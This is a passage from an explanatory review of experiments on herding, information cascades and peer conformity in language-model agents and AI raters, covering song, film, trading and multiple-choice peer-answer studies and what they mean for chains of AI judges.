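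The early choices predicted later shares better than the independent shares did for all thirteen models under strong influence, and for every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. The early choices come from only thirty agents, who read 120 sets of lyrics in total, whereas the independent shares come from 1,440 agents. If no agent had followed the counts, the independent shares should have been the better guide.

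The first 30 agents were not independent of one another, since the second saw the first one's recommendations, so a cascade may have been well under way by the thirtieth. The test shows that the outcome was largely settled by then, but not how few agents that took.

### Reasoning and capability

More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared their results with models' scores on the Intelligence Index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines ten tests. Half of the index's weight goes to agentic tasks, such as office work and banking support, and the rest to areas such as science, coding and factual knowledge. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence, where −1 would mean that divergence always fell as scores rose. Under weak influence it was −0.55, just short of statistical significance.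 The correlation between score and unpredictability, measured relative to each model's own baseline, was about −0.7 in both conditions.

Reasoning models diverged less as a group, averaging about 0.5 under strong influence, against 1.62 for the other models. Their popularity rankings also reflected intrinsic appeal about as well as people's did under weak influence, and better under strong influence, with an average correlation of 0.69 against 0.56 for people. The evidence that language models herd more than people therefore comes mostly from the non-reasoning models, at least by this measure.

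DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, writes out its reasoning before answering. This reasoning mentioned the songs' popularity in every case, in both influence conditions. The counts were therefore part of the reasoning, but this doesn't show how much weight they carried in the final choice.

It is hard to tell whether reasoning itself made the difference, because the reasoning models were also more capable on average, with a mean capability score of 32.0 against 11.4, and the models differed in size, developer and training. There were also several exceptions to the pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5, used without reasoning, stayed closer to its independent result than GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1, which did reason. GPT-4o stayed closer than DeepSeek-V3.1, which has almost twice its capability score. Within the Gemma family, the 12B model stayed closer than the 27B one.

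Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the study, also herded. Under weak influence, the choices of its first 30 agents predicted the later shares considerably better than intrinsic appeal did (0.947 against 0.741). For GPT-5, early agents' choices predicted them slightly less well than appeal did.

Newer models are considerably more capable than any of these. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis had scored Claude Fable 5 at 60, against 48 for the best model in the study. Epoch AI uses a separate scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on that index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Cheap models have improved too. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis scale at an average cost of four cents per task, which would put it above twelve of the thirteen models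 in the study, so a company that chooses its raters by price doesn't have to use a model as weak as Gemma 3 4B.

If the trend held, current models would herd less on this task than the models in the study did. Hashemi and colleagues expect this for simple tasks, but warn that susceptibility could rise again as tasks become harder, or if agents can argue with one another, remember past discussions or gain something by conforming. There is already some evidence that greater capability doesn't always prevent conformity. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) reports that advanced models that did very well alone on a simple visual test gave wrong answers under peer pressure.

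### Randomness, reading and list position

Hashemi and colleagues checked whether three features of the design could have produced the results. One was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a high temperature, a model might make odd early choices that later agents copy. The researchers lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the eight non-reasoning models under strong influence. Making the agents more predictable did not make them better at resisting the crowd. Average divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, and the models stayed in the same order.

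A second check tested the four-song limit. An agent that can read only a twelfth of the list has to skip most songs, so a song with a low count may go unread. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs, divergence fell for all thirteen models, and the average dropped from 1.19 to 0.75. The reading limit therefore explains part of the effect.

The extra reading had much less effect on how predictable the outcomes were. The average difference in a song's share between two worlds fell only from 2.4 to 2.0 percentage points. As a multiple of the independent baseline, unpredictability rose from 8.6 to 13.0, because independent agents became more consistent when they could read more.

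An influence on which songs people sampled could alone explain Music Lab's results, but Hashemi and colleagues say that an early lead made their agents both more likely to choose a song and more likely to approve of it after reading it. An LLM judge that must score every answer it receives is exposed only to the second influence. Researchers could measure the strength of each influence by showing the counts at only one of the two stages.

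The third check was for position bias, a preference for items near the top of a list regardless of their content. In the independent condition, where the order was random, most models chose almost equally from all 48 positions, but Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for the top. The correlation of 0.998 for Gemma 3 4B may therefore be partly due to the sorting as well as the counts. Without sorting, its early choices had a correlation of 0.792 with later shares, still much higher than the 0.305 for appeal.

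Visible counts might also have made agents look more at the top of the list, in which case position bias could explain part of the strong-influence effect in other models. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this by putting the least popular songs first. Agents that follow counts would then choose from the bottom of the list, while agents that favour early positions would choose from the top. Position cannot explain the weak-influence results, because every agent saw a different order.

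### Whether following the counts was a mistake

The agents had some reason to follow the counts. They were choosing songs to recommend to others, so what others had already recommended was relevant. Macy and colleagues note that following the crowd is normal on music download sites, though not in opinion surveys. An agent choosing four titles out of 48, with only the counts and its own supposed tastes to go on, might reasonably treat a high count as a good sign.

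But Banerjee's herd externality applies here too, and it was severe in the weaker models. Two groups of 720 independent agents produced very similar rankings, so each model had stable preferences that the counts could have reflected. Under strong influence, the counts for populations such as Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini lost most of that information. Even if it was reasonable for each agent to defer, the final count was a poor guide to what the same agents would have recommended on their own.

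This does not mean that bad songs won, because the songs had no correct ranking. Intrinsic appeal depends on titles as well as lyrics, since agents might never read a song with a dull title. A cascade could by chance have favoured a song with excellent lyrics that independent agents had overlooked.

Lyrics have no right answer, which also limits what we can learn about graders from the experiment. Forty-eight sets of generated lyrics may not differ much in quality, and a rater with only a slight preference is easy to sway. A judge that can check a calculation or run code has much stronger evidence of its own. The results apply more naturally to tasks where quality is a matter of judgement, such as rating essays or, as Hashemi and colleagues suggest, recommending academic papers for publication.

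Each population in the study also ran on a single model. Agents with the same tastes and the same response to counts may reinforce one another more than a mixed group would. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* offers some support, since differences between agents made a biased consensus less likely in its experiments. However, those agents debated one another rather than just reading a running count.

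Results from worlds of 720 agents may not apply to much smaller or larger groups either. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment where pairs of agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Larger groups became more predictable, until they settled on the same word almost every time, sometimes one that the agents individually disfavoured. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The experiment is not a direct test of popularity counts, because the agents saw only their own recent exchanges and were rewarded for agreeing. But it shows that agents running on the same model can reach opposite outcomes in groups of different sizes, so a pipeline with twenty raters would need its own test.

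## Agents that score in turn and see the running average or count

In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, agents chose which items to read. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, studied a simpler case in which every agent had to score the same film. For each film, one hundred agents gave ratings one after another, in whole numbers from 1 to 10. In some runs, each agent saw the average of the ratings so far.

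The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and several smaller open models, all well behind current ones. Each agent got a film's title, genres and a short overview. The researchers used films that came out after 12 January 2025, so the models could not have learned about them in training. In half of the conditions, each agent also had its own persona, such as a computer enthusiast who wants to get more out of their processor. The average appeared among the film's details as "Movie average rating". The agent got no information about who had given the ratings or how many there were.

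Zhong and colleagues started each sequence with ten random ratings to keep the average from swinging wildly over the first few answers. This also made the starting average arbitrary. If each of the ten was equally likely to be any score from 1 to 10, the film's starting average would usually be within a point of 5.5, and chance would determine whether it was slightly above or below.

### Four outcomes

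Crossing the two conditions gave four different patterns:

| | No average shown | Average shown |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Almost every agent gives the same favourable score | The side that is ahead at the start stays ahead, and the split hardly changes |
| Persona | Scores vary, and neither side gains a lasting lead | Agents disagree at first, then one side's majority grows |

Both patterns in the right-hand column end in near-agreement, but agreement develops differently in each. Without personas, the average anchored opinion from the start, and the last agent was no more likely to side with the majority than the first. With personas, the majority's share rose during the run. The majority had little room to grow without personas because those agents hardly disagreed.

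A hundred anchored scores repeat the starting point, whereas a growing majority makes a slight early lead look decisive in the final tally.

The paper takes its title from a 1974 theory that people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look even larger. Every agent in the experiment had to give a score, so the results show whether scores conform but provide little evidence about silence.

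The measure of opinion is also coarse, because Zhong and colleagues counted scores of 6 or more as positive and 5 or less as negative. If every agent gives the running average rounded to the nearest whole number, a film averaging 5.8 gets a unanimous positive majority and one averaging 5.2 gets a unanimous negative one. The random ratings probably started most films close to that boundary, so some of the opposite majorities may have been only a point apart.

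### What the trend statistics can show

To test whether majorities grew, the researchers calculated the larger side's share of all ratings so far, after each new rating. They then applied two statistics to this series. One was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of readings and d is the difference between a reading's place in time and its place in order of size. The other was the Mann–Kendall statistic, S, which compares every pair of readings and adds 1 if the later one is higher, subtracts 1 if it is lower, and adds nothing if they are equal.

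Suppose the majority's share rises from 60% to 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%. The order in time matches the order of size, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. S is 10, because the later reading is higher in all ten pairs. Now suppose the share is 80% all five times. S is 0, as it should be. But if the software ranks tied readings in the order they appear, every d is again 0 and ρ is again 1. (Giving tied readings their average rank, the usual practice, would make the formula return 0.5, and the standard definition gives no value at all for a series that never varies.)

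Something like this seems to have happened. In both conditions without personas, opinion barely moved and S clustered around 0, yet ρ was close to 1. A high ρ is therefore not enough to show that a majority grew, and the evidence for growth has to come from S. For GPT-4o mini with personas and a visible average, S tended to be positive. Zhong and colleagues say the trend was even stronger in Mistral's 8B model, but they base this on ρ.

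A running share can also keep rising after agents have stopped changing their behaviour. If the first ten agents split 6 to 4 and the other ninety split 80 to 20, the share climbs from 60% to 78%, although the agents' behaviour changed only once. In the condition with personas and no average, which serves as a control, the trends scattered around zero, so the visible average did contribute to the rise, but it is less clear how.

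### How long a bad first score lasts

A simple model shows what a running average does to an early mistake. Suppose raters would give an item a score of v on average if they worked alone. Each rater mixes its own view with the average on display, so the expected score from rater n is

sₙ = (1 − w)v + wAₙ₋₁,

where Aₙ₋₁ is the average of the earlier scores. The weight w is 0 for raters that ignore the average and 1 for raters that copy it.

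Let the first score be 2 points too high and w be 0.5. The second rater sees an average that is 2 points too high and gives a score 1 point too high, which brings the error in the average down to 1.5. The third score is 0.75 too high, and the error falls to 1.25. In general, the error E after n ratings is

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ × [1 − (1 − w)/n].

Multiplying these factors together gives the expected error at any stage:

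| Ratings so far | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

At w = 0.8, the first rater's score carries 43% of the weight in the average of a hundred ratings, compared with 1% if raters ignored the average. The error shrinks as ratings accumulate, but more slowly at higher w. Halving it takes twice as many ratings if raters ignore the average, four times as many at w = 0.5, and 32 times as many at w = 0.8. Reducing it to a tenth of a point in these three cases takes 20, about 510, and about 4.6 million ratings, respectively.

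The error still shrinks toward zero as long as w is below 1, because each new score is expected to be closer to v than the current average is, and so pulls the average in the right direction. The pull weakens in proportion to 1/n, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the small corrections eventually remove the whole error. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a more general model of product ratings, in which the strength of herding can vary from one rater to the next. If that strength always stays below some fixed limit less than 1, the ratings converge on what the population would have said independently. A finite number of fake ratings slows the convergence but does not change the value the ratings converge on.

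Xie and colleagues also found that a platform can speed up the recovery by giving recent ratings more weight in the average it displays. In the example with w = 0.8, weighting each rating by its place in the sequence would cut the error after 100 ratings from 0.85 to 0.44. But an average that relies on fewer ratings is noisier. Without herding, the plain average converges fastest, and even with herding, too much weight on recent ratings slows convergence. They fitted their model to 284 Amazon products and 111 TripAdvisor hotels, and estimated that herding was stronger on TripAdvisor and that a suitable weighting would speed up convergence by 41% on Amazon and 62% on TripAdvisor.

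### How much weight agents give the average

Zhong and colleagues did not estimate w, but there is reason to think it was high. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an index that is 0 if the anchor has no effect and about 1 if the model repeats the anchor. The index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. People score about 0.49, and they anchor even on subjects they partly know.

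As Bose points out, the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, so returning it may have been rational. An agent rating an unfamiliar film is in a similar position. It has a short overview and a figure that looks like an audience score. Deferring to that figure would be sensible if it came from real viewers, but it came from ten random numbers and from other agents that had deferred to them.

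If w depends on what the rater knows, no single value will describe an AI model. The same judge might have a w near 0 when checking a sum it can do itself and near 1 when scoring a film treatment. Tests of single judges, such as the one by Kapetanovic and colleagues, can measure the pull of one earlier score on one kind of task, and the model above then gives a rough estimate of that pull's effect over a long sequence.

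### What would make the error permanent

When w = 1, everyone after the first rater copies the ratings on display. Xie and colleagues give the example of a product that deserves 4.36 stars out of 5. If the first customer gives it one star, its average stays at one star forever.

Lock-in can occur without complete copying. Suppose raters treat every earlier score as an independent opinion of the same value as their own. The tenth rater then gives its own view a weight of one tenth, and the hundredth a weight of one hundredth. This weighting would be right for independent scores, but each score already reflects the ones before it. The nth rating multiplies the error in the average by 1 − 1/n². From the second rating onwards, the product of these factors approaches 1/2, so an average that starts 2 points too high stays at least 1 point too high, however many raters follow. The proof of convergence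 does not cover this case, because w approaches 1 as the ratings accumulate.

Rounding to whole-number scores can also stop the average from reaching the raters' own view. If every rater's own view is 6, the first score is 8, and the running average has weight w = 0.8, the second rater arrives at 7.6 and rounds it to 8. Every later rater does the same, so the average stays at 8. At w = 0.5, the average falls but settles at 7. Coarse verdicts cause the same problem in an information cascade.

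Differences between raters can get a stuck average moving again. In the same example, a rater whose own view was 5 would arrive at 7.4 and answer 7, which would start to lower the average. This may partly explain why opinion in the film experiment moved only when agents had personas.

The growing majorities could also have another explanation. Suppose agents with personas would give a film 7 on average if they worked alone, but the random ratings start the running average at 5.5. The early agents' scores stay close to the middle, and many fall on the negative side. As the average climbs towards 7, more agents answer 6 or above and the positive majority grows. The trend statistics would record this as increasing dominance, although the agents are correcting the random start. To tell this apart from a popularity cascade, the researchers would have to compare each film's winning side with the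 side the same personas favoured when they saw no average. Running each film several times with different random ratings would then show how often those ratings determined the winning side.

### Counts on a question-and-answer site

Another experiment adapted from Music Lab measured how popularity affects which items agents choose to view. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models*, built a site modelled on Quora, where agents could open, like and answer questions. They ran the experiment with GPT-4, GPT-4o and two 70B Llama models, using 60 general questions written by GPT-4 and, separately, 36 scientific ones, such as "Why do black holes exist?"

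Each run normally had 100 turns. In a turn, the agent rated all the questions from 0 to 5, opened one, and carried on until it chose to leave. It then lost all memory of what it had done, but the site kept the counts of views, likes and answers. The researchers shuffled the questions before every choice, so list position could not explain the results. They ran each setting three times. They used views as their measure because likes and answers were often zero.

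Even with the counts hidden, views were very uneven. All four models favoured technology and science among the general questions, and most of them neglected history and the arts. When the counts were visible and started from zero, views became more concentrated for all four models and both sets of questions. The ranking stayed fairly similar to the independent one, with average rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.84.

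Visible popularity thus mostly amplified preferences that the models already had, as one would expect when every visitor is the same model without a persona. Some reshuffling occurred, but its size is hard to judge because two independent runs would also have produced different rankings, and Wu and colleagues do not report how closely such runs agreed.

To create an arbitrary lead, the researchers took the nine questions with the fewest views and started each at 50 views, with all the others at zero. The nine then drew a much larger share of new views than before, and a few became some of the most popular questions on the site. But most of the models' original favourites stayed popular, much as the best songs in Music Lab recovered after Salganik and Watts inverted the ranking.

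The result comes from final totals, so it doesn't show whether the false lead was growing or shrinking by the end. It is also about views, not approval.

### Likes in a simulated microblog

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, let counts build up in a larger and messier setting, a simulation of the Chinese microblogging site Weibo. They gave 558 agents, all running on a small Qwen model, the profiles and connections of real users, and started each run with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek. Over a simulated day, about five agents at a time became active, saw between 7 and 33 posts with their likes and reshares, and chose to read, like, repost or quote them.

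Agents were far more likely to respond to posts that were already popular. When they saw the smallest feed and had no information about what other users normally did, the odds of a response rose about 102-fold for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a post's earlier likes and reshares. A one-unit increase corresponds to multiplying the count, so a single extra like would usually have a much smaller effect.

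The strength of the link depended heavily on the number of posts in the feed and the wording of the prompt. With 33 posts, the published coefficients imply an odds ratio of about 45. When the prompt included a sentence saying that most users who share a post simply repost it, the pattern across feed sizes reversed, and the ratio rose from about 170 with the smallest feed to almost 3,000 with the largest. Adding this sentence changed the apparent influence of popularity more than a fourfold increase in the number of posts did.

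None of these figures measures herding, because Peng and colleagues did not randomise the counts or run a condition without them. All 558 agents ran on the same model, so shared taste could also explain the link. Assigning early likes at random, as Muchnik and colleagues did with false votes on news comments, would separate herding from shared taste.

Likes can also affect later raters by changing the order of a feed. In the simulation described in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 70% of agents' responses went to the first three posts, and the top post did equally well whether or not it was news. If a platform sorted such a feed by likes, an early lead would bring a post more attention, and posts further down would have little chance to catch up. This could preserve that lead even if agents ignored the like counts, much as a similar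 barrier preserved poor choices in van de Rijt's experiment.

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, ranked a feed by likes but mainly studied what agents wrote. Twelve agents with different opinions on a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content, each wrote a short post and voted on one another's posts. In the next round, they saw five of those posts, ranked by likes, and wrote again. After six rounds, their wording was slightly more similar than that of agents who saw only the topic. The difference was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and appeared in both four small models and three somewhat larger ones.

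The feed had less effect on opinions. In the four small models, it reduced the share of agents who kept their side of the argument by about four percentage points, mostly because of one model, and it had no clear effect in the larger models. The comparison also combines two changes, since agents with a feed saw other agents' posts as well as a ranking. Usman and Williamson propose adding an unranked feed to separate them. This still would not show whether early likes attract later ones, because each post collected its votes in one round, before the ranking based on them appeared.

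## When models follow the crowd and when they do not: trading and peer-answer experiments

In a classic test of herding, language models followed the crowd less than people did, and less than they should have. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave four models a trading task from a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals in London. The task resembles the cascade model from the 1990s because each trader has a private signal of known accuracy and can see what earlier traders did.

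### A trading task with a private signal

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Each trader receives a white or a blue signal. White appears 70% of the time if the asset is worth 100 and 30% of the time if it is worth 0, and the odds for blue are the reverse. Each trader sees the current price and the trades so far, and states in advance whether it would buy, sell or do nothing for each colour. The software then picks one trader to act, and a simulated market maker adjusts the price. Each session has eight trades.

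Asking about both colours shows whether a trader's own evidence affects its choice, which a test for an information cascade must establish. Hansen and Lee call it cascade trading when the trader would make the same trade on either colour. Such a trade counts as herding if it follows the majority of earlier trades and as contrarian if it goes against that majority. They call a decision rational if the trader would buy on white and sell on blue, although this is not always the most profitable choice.

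The experiment has three versions. With a fully adjusting price, the market maker fully accounts for every trade, and traders always do best by following their own signals. With a slow price, the market maker doubts that there is any news about the asset and treats most trades as noise, so the price lags behind the evidence and joining the crowd can be profitable. With a fixed price of 50, a trader should ignore its own signal once the numbers of buys and sells differ by two or more, as in the basic cascade model. The finance professionals took part only in the first two versions.

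| Decision | People, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | People, slow price | Models, slow price | Models, fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
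| Buy on blue, sell on white | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

An early draft by Hansen and Lee (2025) tested three models and reported rates of 56–92% for rational decisions and 0–5% for cascades. The figures above come from the newer version, which adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

All of the models' cascade trades went against the majority, so none were herding. Hansen and Lee estimate that people followed the majority regardless of their signal in only about 5% of decisions with full adjustment and 6% with the slow price. The models and people therefore differed much less in how often they herded than in how often they decided rationally.

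### Ignoring the crowd at a cost

Herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions with the slow price and 38% with the fixed price, but the models never herded in those cases.

In one session, the earlier traders had made four buys and one sell, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it would sell on blue. This calculation leaves out the trading history. An informed trader knows that each earlier trade had a 95% chance of coming from someone with a signal, so each additional buy multiplies the odds of a high value by about 2.26. Three more buys than sells make those odds about 11.5 to 1. A blue signal cuts them to about 4.9 to 1, which still makes the asset worth 83, so buying at 62 is the better choice on either colour. The market maker sets the price assuming each trade had only a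 14% chance of coming from an informed trader, so each additional buy multiplies its odds by just 1.17 and the price has only reached 62.

The same omission explains the contrarian trades. In another session, four sells in a row had pushed the price to 15.52. An agent calculated that the asset was worth 30 even with a blue signal and decided to buy, although the low price reflected what the sellers knew.

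Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify the explanations, and it classified 63% of them as valuing the asset from the signal alone. With the slow price, the share was about 99% for both Claude models but 4% for Llama 3. With the fixed price, Llama 3 mentioned the trading history or the market trend in two thirds of its explanations, yet it followed its own signal every time. If the explanations reflect how the models decided, neglect of the history can't account for every model's behaviour. Hansen and Lee caution that the explanations may not reflect this.

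Trading on a private signal can lose the individual trader money but help the market, because the trade adds information for everyone who comes later. Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets of 100 trades each with the slow price. When all traders followed their own signals, the price converged on the asset's true value. When all traders maximised their expected profit, the typical market converged faster. However, the average error never reached zero, because a wrong early signal sent some markets into a lasting cascade.

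### What made the traders herd

When the researchers told the models that herding was optimal, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions with the slow price, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A bank that tuned its trading agents for profit might also lead them to herd, so the models' reluctance to herd in the basic experiment is a poor guide to how such agents would behave.

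Changing the colours also had a large effect. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models were as rational as before, but when the researchers reversed these meanings, rational decisions fell from 99% to 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, while Llama 3 began to herd. In one case, Llama 3 chose to buy at a price of 99 whichever signal it received, citing the rising price and the earlier buys. The colours made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour.

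Hansen and Lee also tried different personas, more random output, payoffs of a million pounds per unit and sessions of twenty trades, but these changes produced almost no herding.

Evidence from simulated markets is more mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a simulation of up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. In another simulation, agents with similar prompts traded in similar ways. Song, in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, links uniform behaviour to agents retrieving the same information. Shared prompts or information can make agents act alike without copying each other, so this behaviour is closer to correlated error than to a cascade. The survey found no study that applied standard herding measures to AI agents in live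 markets.

### Giving up a correct answer

Models follow others much more readily in experiments that show them their peers' answers to a question. These experiments are based on Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group in about 32% of trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%. In the versions for language models, the peers are usually just text in the prompt.

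Larger groups have more influence. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models, first on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. One wrong peer reversed 11.2% of the models' correct answers, and a unanimous group of four reversed 22.8%. When models gave up a correct answer under pressure from the group, they chose the group's answer 84% of the time, so the pressure did not simply confuse them.

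A single correct dissenter in a wrong group reduced these reversals by 7.5 percentage points. The paper attributes this to what the dissenter said rather than to the loss of unanimity, which is how a dissenter affects people. The models also treated a stated reason as evidence, but a confident tone made them more suspicious.

Models are easier to sway when they are uncertain. Even with a dissenter present, the peers reversed 46% of correct answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 55% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, compared with 15% on MMLU. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) measured confidence directly, using the probability a model assigned to its first answer. Repeating a wrong answer in the prompt reversed 66.5% of correct answers overall, and 77.3% of those initially given with less than 90% confidence.

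Hu and Qu got models to change their answers without mentioning any peers, by including the line "The answer is B" six times in the prompt. This reversed 66.5% of answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt asked the model to check its answer without suggesting what it should be. Attributing the six lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Most of the apparent deference to peers in this experiment was therefore a response to repeated text. Repeating one line could even be more persuasive than adding speakers. The six models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

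This matters for rating systems because the same verdict can appear in a judge's context several times, for example in a score, a summary and a log. If a judge responds to repetition as these models did, one earlier opinion could have the influence of several.

### Who the peers are

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open models, each facing seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. They kept the wrong answers the same and changed the peers' labels. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases. This rose to 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another.

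Even a meaningless division into blue and green groups had this effect, and it produced the largest drop, to 4.2% for peers from the other colour. Models followed other AI systems slightly more than unlabelled peers (17.4%), but a human majority had about the same influence as an unlabelled one. AI judges in a chain might therefore herd a little more if they can see that the earlier judges are also AI systems.

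Adding one peer with the correct answer did not reliably help. If the majority and the dissenter both belonged to the model's own group, the model gave in about as often as it did without the dissenter. If only the majority did, the model gave in more often, in 21.4% of cases. These results are less encouraging than the 7.5-point reduction on MMLU, and suggest adding a dissenter to a panel can make the model more likely to give in.

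Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic rate, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group identity. Some training seems to make models sensitive to credentials. The rate rose to 19.6% when Soffer and colleagues described the peers who gave wrong answers as "safety-aligned", and fell to 6.2% when they said those peers were not.

### Easier to mislead than to correct

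Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested whether following a group corrects errors as often as it causes them. They gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

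When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6%. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7%. The harm thus increased by 47 percentage points and the benefit by 19.

The choice of baseline exaggerates this difference. In the split group, the right answer had three votes and each wrong answer had one, which would protect right answers and help correct wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost regardless of whether the group was right. It abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when the group was wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when the group was right. But it also corrected 55.6% of its errors with the split group, so the measured benefit of unanimous peers was less than half the measured harm.

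Qu and colleagues also caution that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that a peer's bare answer may not be enough to solve them. Their experiment is convincing evidence that wrong peers can do a great deal of harm, but weaker evidence that models are inherently more receptive to wrong answers than to right ones.

Wrong groups also made models' existing errors more alike. When a model had already got a question wrong, it switched to the group's wrong answer 57% of the time. A later rater who counted answers would see growing support for one error, even though some of that support came from models that had never known the right answer.

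The experiment's results on authority labels are harder to interpret. As the number of peers with titles such as "research director" rose from one to five, models switched to those peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But the untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, so each added title also meant one more vote for the titled peers' answer. In a simpler comparison, adding one title to the split group raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%.

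### Populations stuck with an opinion their members disfavour

Most of these experiments fix the peers' answers, so they can't show how conformity builds up. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied that process in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using populations of agents that each held one of two opinions. At each step, the software picked an agent at random, showed it all the other agents' current opinions and asked which of the two it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous choice.

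The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to "globalism" and "nationalism". Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose A followed the same curve:

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning, which is positive if they favour A. A population can remain stuck with the opinion its members disfavour if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

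√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

If β is 2, this limit is about 0.27. When h is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time. If 95% of the population supports B, the same agent chooses A only about 6% of the time, and the population settles at roughly 94% support for B, although every member leans towards A. If h were 0.3, an agent that sees an even split would choose A 77% of the time, and the population would always return to A.

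Van de Rijt's condition for a lasting lead is that the next agent's probability of choosing the leading option is at least equal to that option's current share. The S-shaped response of these models can be steep enough to meet this condition.

The formula predicts that populations can get stuck on the disfavoured opinion in more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested this by starting populations with 95% support for the disfavoured opinion, and the formula correctly identified which pairs stayed stuck and which recovered. For example, Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on its less favoured view of gender classification, but it always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels.

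Temporary pressure can move a population into such a state. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a population of 50, then removed them, and the population kept the new opinion. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

These populations started with a large majority or acquired one from outside. Gemma agents that started evenly split consistently settled on the view of gender they favoured. The first few ratings in a sequence are different because a single vote is already a majority of 100%. With β of 2 and h of 0.2, the first agent has a 31% chance of voting for B. If it did, and agents responded to one vote as they do to a unanimous population, the next agent would have only a 4% chance of choosing A. De Marzo and colleagues did not test this, and agents may well give less weight to a lead of one vote.

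De Marzo and colleagues' agents also had little information besides the other agents' opinions. The prompt listed those opinions and asked for a choice, without giving any arguments or evidence, and the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum where possible. This may be why they report that more advanced models followed the majority more closely, whereas Hashemi and colleagues found the opposite in the song experiment.

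### How group size changes the role of luck

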